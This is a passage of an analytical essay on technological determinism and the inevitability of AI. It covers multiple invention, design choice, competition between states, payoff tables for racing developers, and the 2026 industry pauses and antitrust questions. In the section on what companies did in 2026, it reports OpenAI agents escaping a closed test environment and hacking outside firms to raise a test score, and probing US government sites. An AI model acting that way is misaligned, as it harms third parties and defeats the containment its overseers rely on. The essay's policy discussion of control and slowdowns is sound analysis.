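Technological determinism contains two separate claims. The first is that technology develops by its own logic, with each invention leading to the next regardless of what society wants. The second is that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Someone can believe that the printing press transformed Europe and also that Europeans might easily have ignored it. The inevitability argument depends on the first claim and extends it from what engineers will invent to what everyone else will use.

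In 1994 the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three things that people mean by the term:

- In the nomological sense (from the Greek word for law), the laws of nature and the present state of technology fix what comes next, and society has to adapt.
- In the normative sense, technology seems to run by itself because people have let efficiency and profit settle questions that they could have settled by other values.
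- In the sense of unintended consequences, technology escapes control because nobody foresees its effects.

Bimber thought that only the nomological sense counts as determinism. A society that defers to efficiency can stop doing so, and an effect nobody foresaw may still have been avoidable. The inevitability argument needs something close to the nomological sense, since it depends on the claim that nothing a government chooses will matter.

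Few scholars defend the view that technology follows a course of its own. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, doubts that nomological determinists, who hold this view, exist outside popular media. He notes that Winner and the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, whom critics often call determinists, thought that technology ran by itself largely because societies had failed to examine it politically. He also quotes the historian Rosalind Williams, who sees "market determinism reified in a technological product" more than technological determinism, meaning that people mistake market pressure for a property of machines.

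The political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to rescue the idea of technological determinism in a 2015 article. He complained that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another, and proposed treating it as a family of claims that differ in emphasis. Some stress how far technology develops independently of what people want, others how strongly it shapes their lives, and each can hold under some conditions and fail under others. He considers scale the most important condition. A historian studying one factory will find managers, engineers and unions making choices, but most of those choices cancel out when a historian compares continents over five centuries.

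People apply determinist reasoning to AI whatever their politics. In *AI for Everyone?*, a 2021 collection of critical essays, Verdegem describes governments and businesses that already assumed AI was inevitable, a year before ChatGPT. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* uses an example from the left, an October 2025 video in which Senator Bernie Sanders warns that AI could wipe out the working class, though he never uses the term "technological determinism".

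### Inventions that several people made at once

The best evidence that technology has a logic of its own is that people working independently keep inventing the same things. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 cases. It includes the telephone, by Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray in 1876, and the same process for making aluminium, by Charles Hall and Paul Héroult in 1886 and 1887. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes an essay that adds the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each invented in the 1930s. According to the essay, the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases by 1961, and he noticed that scholars had been arriving independently at the idea of multiple discovery since the early nineteenth century.

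Ogburn's explanation was that inventors combine what already exists, so the more a society has to invent with, the more it invents, roughly as money grows at compound interest. Nobody could have built a street car in the last ice age, but once engineers had rails, generators and motors, four of them built electric ones between 1881 and 1888. Merton went further, according to the historian John Hedley Brooke, and held that simultaneous discovery is the rule and lone discoveries are what need explaining. He thought several people would have made most of those discoveries if the first had not published and so forestalled the rest. He cited scientists' anxiety about being first, which would make little sense if nobody else were close to the same discovery.

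This supports part of what Dally told the Senate. If one country closes a laboratory, researchers elsewhere will probably find the same algorithm, and perhaps soon.

The 1922 list is weaker evidence than its length suggests, though. It counts inventors of the sewing machine who worked sixteen years apart and three discoverers of a theorem in number theory whose work spans nearly a century, and several entries record only rival claims to have been first. The list also can't show how common independent invention is, because Ogburn and Thomas left out inventions that only one person made. According to (Roughly) Daily, the economist Matt Clancy tentatively estimates that 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous, and that there is perhaps an 8% chance that someone will reinvent a given invention within ten years. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy adds that independent discovery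 is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. AI is such an idea, so the case for its inevitability is stronger than the averages suggest. Merton could also argue that the averages are low because people drop an idea once someone else publishes it. He may be right, but then his theory is almost as hard to refute as Mechanize's claim about decisive advantages.

The main limitation of this evidence is that it concerns invention rather than use. Whittle and von Ohain's work shows that the jet engine was within reach in the 1930s, but not whether an airport has to accept jets at night, which its neighbours and their government can decide. Even Ogburn, often called a radical determinist, counted a society's hostility to novelty among the things that affect how much it invents.

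### How people choose between designs

Since the 1980s the main opposition to determinism has come from sociologists who study the social construction of technology. They follow a machine from its early days, when people still disagree about what it is for. In the best-known study, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984) looked at the bicycle. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s was fast, and its danger was part of its appeal to young men but put off women and older men. John Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists laughed at it until riders who used it began to win. Then they wanted it for speed, and the low-wheeled bicycle with air tyres prevailed. Pinch and Bijker argue that although this design now seems obviously best, "best" had no agreed meaning until these groups stopped arguing about what a bicycle should do.

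A determinist can fairly answer that the low-wheeled bicycle did win almost everywhere, and that nobody has brought back the high wheel. Close study shows that people argued along the way, but not that they could easily have settled on a different design.

Winner's best example is harder to answer in this way, because the losers were people rather than designs. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes, and plant breeders developed tomatoes tough enough to survive it. The machine was expensive and suited large farms. Winner reported in 1980 that the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and that some 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. He found no plot against small farmers. Scientists, engineers and large growers had each pursued what was profitable, with public money, and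 a university that wanted to help small farms could have funded different machines. Winner thought some technologies leave less choice, and that an atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command in any country that has one.

Feenberg's *Critical Constructivism* extends the same approach to politics, studying particular designs together with the public controversies they provoke. All this work gives a strong account of the terms on which people adopt a technology, such as who owns the harvester, what it costs and who loses a job. It offers much less evidence on whether mechanical harvesting could have been kept off the world's farms permanently.

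### Competition between societies

Dafoe's own contribution is a mechanism that would make technology look self-driving over long periods even though people choose it at every step. He calls it military–economic adaptationism, and it works like this:

1. Societies differ in the technologies they accept and in the institutions they build around them.
2. Some of these choices make a society richer or stronger in war.
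3. Societies that chose otherwise lose ground to their rivals. Some lose markets or territory, and others copy the rival before that happens.
4. After enough rounds, the societies that are left have made similar choices.

Japan's rulers, for example, tightly limited trade and contact with foreigners from the 1630s. In 1853 the United States sent steam warships to demand that Japan open its ports, and by 1873 Japan had a new government, a railway and a conscript army. The restrictions had held for the first two hundred years, while no rival was both able and inclined to force Japan to open, though looking at the whole period can make it seem that Japan could not have stayed out of the industrial world.

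If two countries have equal economies and one grows half a per cent a year faster because it adopts a technology, its economy will be about 5% larger after ten years, a gap the other country can tolerate. After a hundred years it will be about 65% larger and able to pay for a much bigger army. A country can therefore easily keep a law against the technology for ten years, but may not be able to keep it for a century.

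The mechanism also depends on what the technology does. Competition between states puts a country at a disadvantage if it refuses steel or gunpowder, but hardly affects one that keeps chatbots out of primary schools or makes hospitals tell patients when software has read their scans, because neither rule reduces wealth or power much. A rule can even help a country compete if it prevents expensive accidents. Dafoe treats his mechanism as one case of a more general process of selection, which other forces can also drive. Cyclists' tastes selected the low-wheeled bicycle, and a legislature can select technologies too. Dafoe's mechanism leaves open how far states could suspend their rivalry by holding back together, which is a question about bargaining.

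So the mechanism gives little support to the claim that one country's AI law will fail within a decade, unless the advantage from AI is very large. If AI added five per cent a year to growth instead of half a per cent, the gap would pass 60% after ten years instead of a hundred years. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize expect an advantage on that scale, and much of the disagreement about inevitability is about whether they are right.

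### Whether AI will transform society

Fisher and Severini, who studied this disagreement, use the term "transformationalists" for people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across many kinds of task) to transform society, and "sceptics" for those who doubt it. Both groups divide into strong and weak camps, with Vinge and Bostrom in different camps among the transformationalists. Weak sceptics also make long-range forecasts but predict slower progress. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead.

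Vinge's 1993 paper gave three drivers of the change it predicted: competition to build the most powerful machines, technical progress that keeps accelerating, and an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. These three remain the standard case for expecting that change.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to turn the case into a law. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off. But he argues that each technology helps people build the next, so history consists of "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, which together make an exponential. He calls this the law of accelerating returns, traces it back to the Big Bang, and uses it to predict that human and artificial intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s. Kurzweil is a clear example of a nomological determinist. Critics often accuse him of arguing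 for a religion.

His main opponent, Theodore Modis, supplied much of the data that Kurzweil used. Modis says that growth under competition always meets limits and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they differ only about when the curve will level off. The data can't easily settle this, because an S-curve and an exponential look alike at first. With a ceiling L and growth rate k, the two formulas are

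$$S(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad E(t)=L\,e^{k(t-t_0)}$$

where t₀ is the moment when the S-curve reaches half its ceiling. When S is at a tenth of L, E is only about 11% higher. At t₀ it is twice as high, but by then the fast growth is half over.

Both methods have produced bad forecasts. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%, but it is now around 92%. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who started from the doubling of coal output, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

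Fisher and Severini conclude that the two camps disagree more about history than about machines. Expecting AGI soon requires believing that intelligence doesn't depend on biology, that long-run trends are a sound basis for forecasts, and that technical progress will keep accelerating. In their view, none of these beliefs can be proved scientifically. Even the expert surveys Bostrom relied on in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew on people already interested in the subject. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, and in the more recent survey only 31% of the people asked had replied. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has attributed his worry about extinction partly to being "mildly depressed".

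They published in January 2025, and events have since answered some of the doubts they collected from sceptics. One was that AI learns by imitating people and so may not do better than people. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991, as OpenAI (October 2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) quotes a leading researcher's view that another OpenAI proof, of the Unique Games Conjecture, introduces a completely new construction. Another doubt was that models would decay as they trained on text written by earlier models. Anthropic's models were instead improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, according to the evaluator METR (November 2026) in *Independent Assessment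 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

The evidence is mixed on whether good ideas are getting harder to find. Fisher and Severini cite work suggesting that research productivity halves about every thirteen years. In mathematics, however, productivity has recently risen. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been solved in six months, when the previous record for a year was four. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) concluded that in the laboratory sciences AI moves the bottleneck to later stages such as testing.

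Other doubts remain. The economist Daron Acemoglu applied his version of the imitation argument only to tasks where nobody can say clearly what a good result is. A proof is either right or wrong, so the results in mathematics don't bear on what he said about management or design. He also expected modest economic effects, and American output per hour was only 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026). An employer can ignore the philosopher John Searle's argument that a machine can't truly understand anything, because it concerns the nature of minds.

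Fisher and Severini overstated how much of the dispute evidence cannot settle. A person who doubted in 2025 that AI could surpass human experts at anything intellectual was making a factual claim, and it was false. Fisher and Severini's argument is stronger for the long run, where Adams's curve and Modis's both failed. More capable AI makes Dafoe's mechanism faster and stronger, but the mechanism still works through countries losing to other countries, and a rule that barely weakens a country's position gives its rivals little advantage.

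### Forecasts that help to come true

In 1948 Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, using the example of a sound bank that fails because a rumour that it is about to fail leads depositors to rush to withdraw their money. Merton required the belief to be false at the start. If the bank was already insolvent, the rumour was correct. The same condition applies to AI. Critics who say that AI is spreading only because executives keep predicting it are making a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and they need evidence for it as much as the executives do for their prediction.

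Belief matters most where the value of a technology to one user depends on how many others use it. In a group of 100 firms, for example, 20 might gain from adopting AI whatever the others did, and 30 might have no use for it. The other 50 would gain only if at least half of all firms adopted it, because software suppliers and job applicants would then be ready for it. A forecast that everyone believes comes true when the number of firms that then choose to adopt equals the number forecast.

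| Number of adopters everyone expects | Number that adopt |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 20 |
| 70 | 70 |
| 90 | 70 |

A forecast that 20 firms will adopt the product and a forecast that 70 will would each come true if the firms believed it, so a confident speaker could move them from one outcome to the other. No forecast could raise the number to 90, because the last thirty firms have no use for the product. If all seventy firms would have gained from adopting it regardless of what the others did, the forecast would make no difference. Much present use of AI is probably like that. A programmer who finds that a coding assistant saves her an hour a day doesn't need to know what other programmers do.

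Sociologists of expectations, notably Harro van Lente and Arie Rip in the 1990s, found that a promise becomes a requirement once enough people in an industry accept it. Moore's law is their clearest case. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. By the 1990s chip companies were publishing joint road maps that set out what each part of the industry had to achieve to stay on schedule. Each company invested at that pace because it expected its suppliers and rivals to do so. Vinge and Kurzweil both took the growth of computer hardware as their model for technology in general, so some of their evidence that technology follows its own course came from an industry that was following a plan. The plan worked only because physics allowed chips to improve at that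 pace, which it would not have allowed for the speed of airliners.

Funders reward this sort of confidence. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, which defines determinism as "if x, then y", observes that venture capitalists want to hear it in sales pitches, as does America's National Science Foundation. A founder who says her product will certainly change medicine is more likely to get the money to try. Similarly, Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors among the largest companies and states believed it was. Their point, like Vinge's about rivalry, concerns the builders of AI more than its users.

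A speaker's financial interest is a reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast false. Carmakers had an interest in predicting that everyone would drive, and in many countries nearly everyone did. Money and belief don't reliably produce adoption, though. Blockchain and the metaverse had both, but were not adopted as widely as their promoters predicted. Merton also described forecasts that prove false because people act on them, and people who predict catastrophe from AI usually hope that theirs will.

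### Belief as a habit of government

Dotson examines what happens when citizens and officials share a belief in technological determinism. He calls determinism a "governing mentality", a set of half-noticed assumptions that makes some policies seem unthinkable. Its central idea is that if people can build something, they ought to. He thinks this idea fails because it implies that people build everything feasible, and some promising technologies have gone nowhere. But the belief can still come true in a sense. Officials who think their job is to help citizens adapt to new technology won't steer it. Unsteered technology then shapes society, which gives the next officials more reason to believe that steering is impossible.

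Dotson's main historical example is American farming. In the middle of the twentieth century, politicians and companies used the new word "agribusiness" to present large industrial farms as the natural next stage of agriculture. He thinks this helped to justify the subsidies that made large farms dominant. This is a reasonable account, but it leaves open how much the word contributed. Large farms also had lobbyists, cheap fuel and machines like the tomato harvester, and might have won the subsidies without it.

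People who feel powerless over technology can also be right. Dotson again quotes Williams, who remarks that even if scholars refute determinism, "the experience of technological inevitability is convincing". An American in a distant suburb needs a car because of building codes, road plans and the lack of buses. Governments could change all of these, but not quickly and not at one resident's request. Dotson calls the situation a Catch-22 because people would believe they could steer technology if they saw it done, but it won't be done until they believe it. He offers the Amish as a counterexample, since they treat each new technology as something for the community to accept or refuse.

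One argument for light regulation doesn't rely on inevitability. Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet and later an executive at Google, popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation". Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, developed it into a principle in 2014. He argued that governments should let people try new technologies by default, unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and should deal with problems as they appear. Thierer stresses that nobody can predict what inventors will come up with, so he is not a determinist. He also believes that regulation can do great damage to growth, so he thinks law matters a lot.

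Dotson objects that this leaves out the people who are harmed, such as taxi drivers whose incomes fall when ride-sharing apps arrive. Under Thierer's default, they get a say only after the harm. Dotson adds that Thierer attacks an extreme version of precaution, in which nobody may try anything until it is proved safe. Thierer borrows his criticism of "trial without error" from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, but Wildavsky wanted trials kept small enough for people to learn from the mistakes, which is itself a kind of regulation.

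Dotson feared that the phrase "permissionless innovation" would spread from think tanks to government, and cited Tom Wheeler, the head of the US Federal Communications Commission, who in 2015 defended the right of innovators to introduce products "without asking anyone's permission". But Wheeler was proposing net neutrality, a rule to stop internet providers from favouring some websites over others. He used the same language to argue for regulating internet providers so that other companies could innovate.

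### Momentum and lock-in

The historian Thomas Hughes offered a way to combine the determinists' evidence with the constructivists'. He studied large technical systems such as electricity grids, and found that they are easy to shape when new but very hard to change once money, skills and habits depend on them. He called this technological momentum. In one of his cases, the German chemical company BASF built huge plants during the First World War to make ammonia under high pressure, for explosives and fertiliser. After the war it looked for other uses for the equipment and for the engineers who knew this kind of chemistry. It made methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol cost far more than ordinary petrol, and by 1933 the company, now part of the combine IG Farben, had invested so much in it that it accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government. This outcome was not inevitable,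 but each step made the next one easier to take than to refuse.

Economists call a related effect lock-in, where people stay with a technology because switching would cost too much, even if they would not choose it when starting over. Héder (2021), in *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism*, instead defines lock-in as the ability of a few actors to force later generations onto a particular path. He suggests that the rush to regulate AI may reflect how much lock-in people expect from it.

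AI is gaining momentum unevenly. Data centres and their power connections will last for decades. The chips inside them lose most of their value within several years, so their owners have to keep deciding whether to buy more, and a government has repeated chances to influence that decision. Skills and office routines change more slowly. A firm that has stopped training junior staff because software does their work can't easily reverse that choice, since in ten years it will have no senior staff who learned the trade.

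Default settings can lock people in even faster. In January 2025 Microsoft added its AI assistant Copilot to its household office subscriptions and raised the price. Customers who did nothing ended up paying for it. Australia's consumer regulator sued that October, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers by not telling them clearly that they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. This kind of adoption results from a company's decision rather than from the technology itself, and a rule requiring companies to ask customers first could quickly change it.

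If Hughes is right, the forecast that AI will become hard to steer is a reason to regulate early. But as the British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980, nobody knows early on what harms a technology will cause, and by the time they know, changing it has become expensive. Lawmakers who ban a use of AI too soon may ban the wrong one. A duty to report accidents does less damage if it proves mistaken, and it helps people learn about harms sooner.

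## The reply that someone else will do it anyway

A government can slow a technology at home, and a company can hold back its own product, but neither controls its rivals. This is the best support the inevitability argument has. It requires only a few well-funded competitors who would each lose by stopping alone, not a belief in fate or a law of history. Vinge relied on it when he predicted that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligence first. So did more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies who signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, and said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses game theorists' name for this kind of situation.

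### Two developers and one market

Suppose that developers A and B sell competing AI models in a market worth 100 in total (say, billions of dollars). Each can hold back, which means testing every model thoroughly before building the next, or it can race. If both do the same thing, they split the market equally. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Racing also creates risks, such as accidents or a public backlash. Each developer that races causes expected damage of 25 to itself and 25 to the other.

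| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | −5, 55 |
| A races | 55, −5 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 50 by holding back and 55 by racing. If B races, A gets −5 by holding back and 0 by racing. Either way, A gets 5 more by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 0, although each would have gotten 50 if both had held back.

A can sincerely want a slower industry and still race. By racing, it gains market share worth 30 and suffers damage worth 25, and it has no financial reason to count the damage it does to B. The table leaves out people outside the two companies. If an accident would hurt them too, racing is worse for the world but just as attractive to A.

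Holding back alone does help here, since it halves the danger when B races. Anthropic thinks the real situation is less favourable. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the company argued a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Felstead also describes a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

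### What a rule has to do

Now suppose that a government fines any developer that races 20, and always catches it.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | −5, 35 |
| A races | 35, −5 | −20, −20 |

Under the rule, holding back is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so neither has to trust the other. The rule also makes both companies richer, so a company can honestly ask for a law imposing restrictions it would not adopt voluntarily. Freese (2026) concludes more generally in *Competition Is Not an Excuse* that "somebody else will do it" is no objection to collective rules and is "almost the textbook reason we create them".

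The rule works only if developers expect to be caught. Racing was worth 5 more than holding back, so the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 5. With a fine of 20, inspectors must catch more than one cheat in four. If they catch one in ten, the fine must be above 50, and at some point a fine is larger than the company can pay. Because secret training is hard to detect from outside, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given such access to six people from METR. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The evaluators can expose cheating but have no power to impose fines.

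Even without a law, two developers may restrain each other because they face the same choice with every new model. If each holds back only if the other did last time, a developer that cheats gains an extra 5 once and then loses 50 in every later round. This works only if each can see what the other is doing and both expect later rounds. A developer that expects one lead to settle the contest for good has no later losses to fear, and Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize expect AI to give that sort of advantage.

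A rule is hardest to agree on when one player prefers to race. If player A thinks the danger is imaginary, and expects to get 70% of the market from a race and 50% from mutual restraint, it will refuse any agreement to hold back, however good the inspections. A government can impose a rule on a company that thinks this way, but nobody can impose one on the United States or China.

### When each side would hold back if the other did

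The first table assumed that the second developer to race adds as much danger as the first. But one reckless developer may cause most of the damage. Suppose that the first to race causes damage of 40 to each developer, and the second adds only 10 more.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | −20, 40 |
| A races | 40, −20 | 0, 0 |

The market is the same as before, and the damage when both race still totals 50 each, but the incentives have changed. If B holds back, A prefers to hold back too, because 50 is more than 40. If B races, A prefers to race. Both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one the developers reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks the chance that B will hold back is *p*, holding back earns it 70*p* − 20 on average and racing earns it 40*p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds.

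Game theorists call this an assurance game. Inspections, public promises and shared safety standards can be enough without fines, because a developer that is confident that its rival will cooperate gains nothing by cheating. The forecast can be self-fulfilling here too, since a developer that hears often enough that everyone will race has good reason to race.

Public statements make it hard to tell which game the AI companies are playing. Felstead quotes Anthropic's expectation that it would slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" in a way that others could verify. A company in the assurance game would mean this, but a company in the first game would also have a reason to say it, because it would like its rivals to stop. The verification condition makes the statement more credible, since a company that planned to cheat would have reason to avoid being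 checked.

### What the companies did in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts models that developers share. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training, and a week later he told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI.

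*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that no lab had solved the problem of controlling and monitoring its models well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei said that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. By 2026 AI was helping to build its own successors, and he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. His plan has three steps: evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to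 Slow AI Development*, reported that two of his main competitors backed his call the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed.

OpenAI paused again later that month, after its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counts this as the second halt in three months. Axios (August 2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, had also reported a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, so the number depends on what counts as a pause. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated the end of the September pause to 1 October. The company has since kept its most advanced training off the live internet and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

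These pauses weaken the claim that no company can risk stopping. OpenAI stopped while its competitors carried on, and it expects to do so again. But it stopped only for weeks, and only after its systems had publicly broken rules. A short halt may be good business if it prevents another scandal. A halt long enough to drive away its customers would be a much better test of the first table, but no leading lab has tried one.

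Amodei thinks caution can benefit a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the first table, holding back becomes the better choice if the reputation it earns is worth more than 5. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has an obvious interest in the story being believed. Recruits might well be drawn to a company that publishes risk reports and still leave if its models fell a year behind.

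There is plenty of evidence that the race continued. Axios estimated that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and Trump called it "morally binding". The same day, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. The accord carries no fines, so in the first game it would change nothing unless the signatories cared a lot about their reputations. In the assurance game it could help, if the audits are good enough for each company to trust the others. Amodei called the accord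 only "a start", and in November he proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

### Why an agreement among companies may be illegal

The payoff table for two cautious developers would also fit two cement makers who agree to produce less so that prices rise. Each maker earns more if both keep the agreement, but each is tempted to break it. Competition law exists to make such agreements fail. Customers lose when cement makers restrain themselves, while a slowdown in AI might protect people from an accident. The developers' payoffs alone don't show whether their restraint would harm or protect other people.

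On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on the day of Amodei's essay, and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July petition. They object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

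Section 1 of America's Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, but three executives who publicly backed a rival's essay may not have agreed to anything. Felstead had described the antitrust risk three months earlier. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements but automatically condemn some, including agreements to limit output, and a joint pause looks like one of these. In a case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding, the Supreme Court refused to consider the defence that competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI because its dangers are so large and fall mostly on outsiders, but a company that guessed wrong could owe three times the damage it caused.

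Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause credible, but a plaintiff's lawyer in an antitrust case would look for the same things as proof of an agreement between the companies. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting the work. Senator Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, because he feared they would collude. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

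Felstead points to a simpler solution, in which Congress would require developers to stop when their models crossed a set threshold of capability. The antitrust problem would then largely disappear, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He thought Congress was unlikely to do this soon. Still, antitrust law mainly obstructs private agreements to hold back, which is a reason to prefer regulation to a promise among executives.

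### An agreement between the United States and China

An American law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. In *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (The Irish Times, June 2026), Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the *Financial Times*, proposed a "technological disarmament pact" between the United States and China, arguing that it would make everyone feel more secure. Feeling secure matters most in the assurance game, where each side races mainly because it fears the other.

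The American and Chinese governments have moved a little in this direction. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article for an advocacy group that backs the president, quotes Trump as saying in May that he and Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". In September they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), and the White House said that a regular dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Exchanging information about accidents falls far short of limiting anyone's models, but it requires little of either government and gives each some idea of what the other is worried about.

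The most immediate objection to a pact is that the American president doesn't want one. Condon reports that Trump thinks fears of AI are overblown and that he told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. His position is close to that of the player who expects to win 70 from a race. Amodei takes the dangers very seriously but opposes a full stop. He considers it infeasible and undesirable, since he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that people can build it safely. He wants slower progress, talks with China and, in the meantime, continued American limits on chip exports.

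Verification is the other large obstacle. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts have in mind something like nuclear arms control, with inspections and mutual limits. Inspectors can count missiles and could probably find the largest data centres, but they would find it much harder to tell whether engineers had found a way to train a better model with the same chips. A limit on new training would also not affect models that people have already downloaded. A pact between two countries would leave out developers in a third, though they would need enormous sums of money to take advantage.

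The difficulty of the bargain depends heavily on what a lead is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks what it means to lead in AI, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. The first table shows why this matters. If a developer that raced alone took 70 of the market instead of 80, it would end up with 45, less than the 50 it gets when both hold back. A developer that held back while its rival raced would get 5, more than the 0 it gets when both race. Each would then do better by holding back whatever the other did, and the dilemma would vanish without any treaty. Politicians who describe every lead as decisive encourage the belief that makes racing rational, so they need to show that it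 is true.

### Whether it matters that I do it

In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, explained on his blog why he kept improving models he expected to match his own skills within a year. If he slacked off or sabotaged the training, he wrote, other companies' models "would develop all the same". *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his conclusion as "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

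The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did the research, but says that somebody else will do it if he refuses. Glover thought people should judge acts largely by their consequences, so he could not simply dismiss the excuse. He looked for consequences that the excuse leaves out, such as the example a refusal sets for others.

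Glover separated this excuse from another, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. To rebut the second excuse, he imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, yet they all go hungry as before. Glover concluded that people must count tiny harms as fractions of a large one. An engineer who does a thousandth of the work on a dangerous model can't treat his share as nothing. But this argument doesn't answer Liu's claim that his share of the harm would happen without him.

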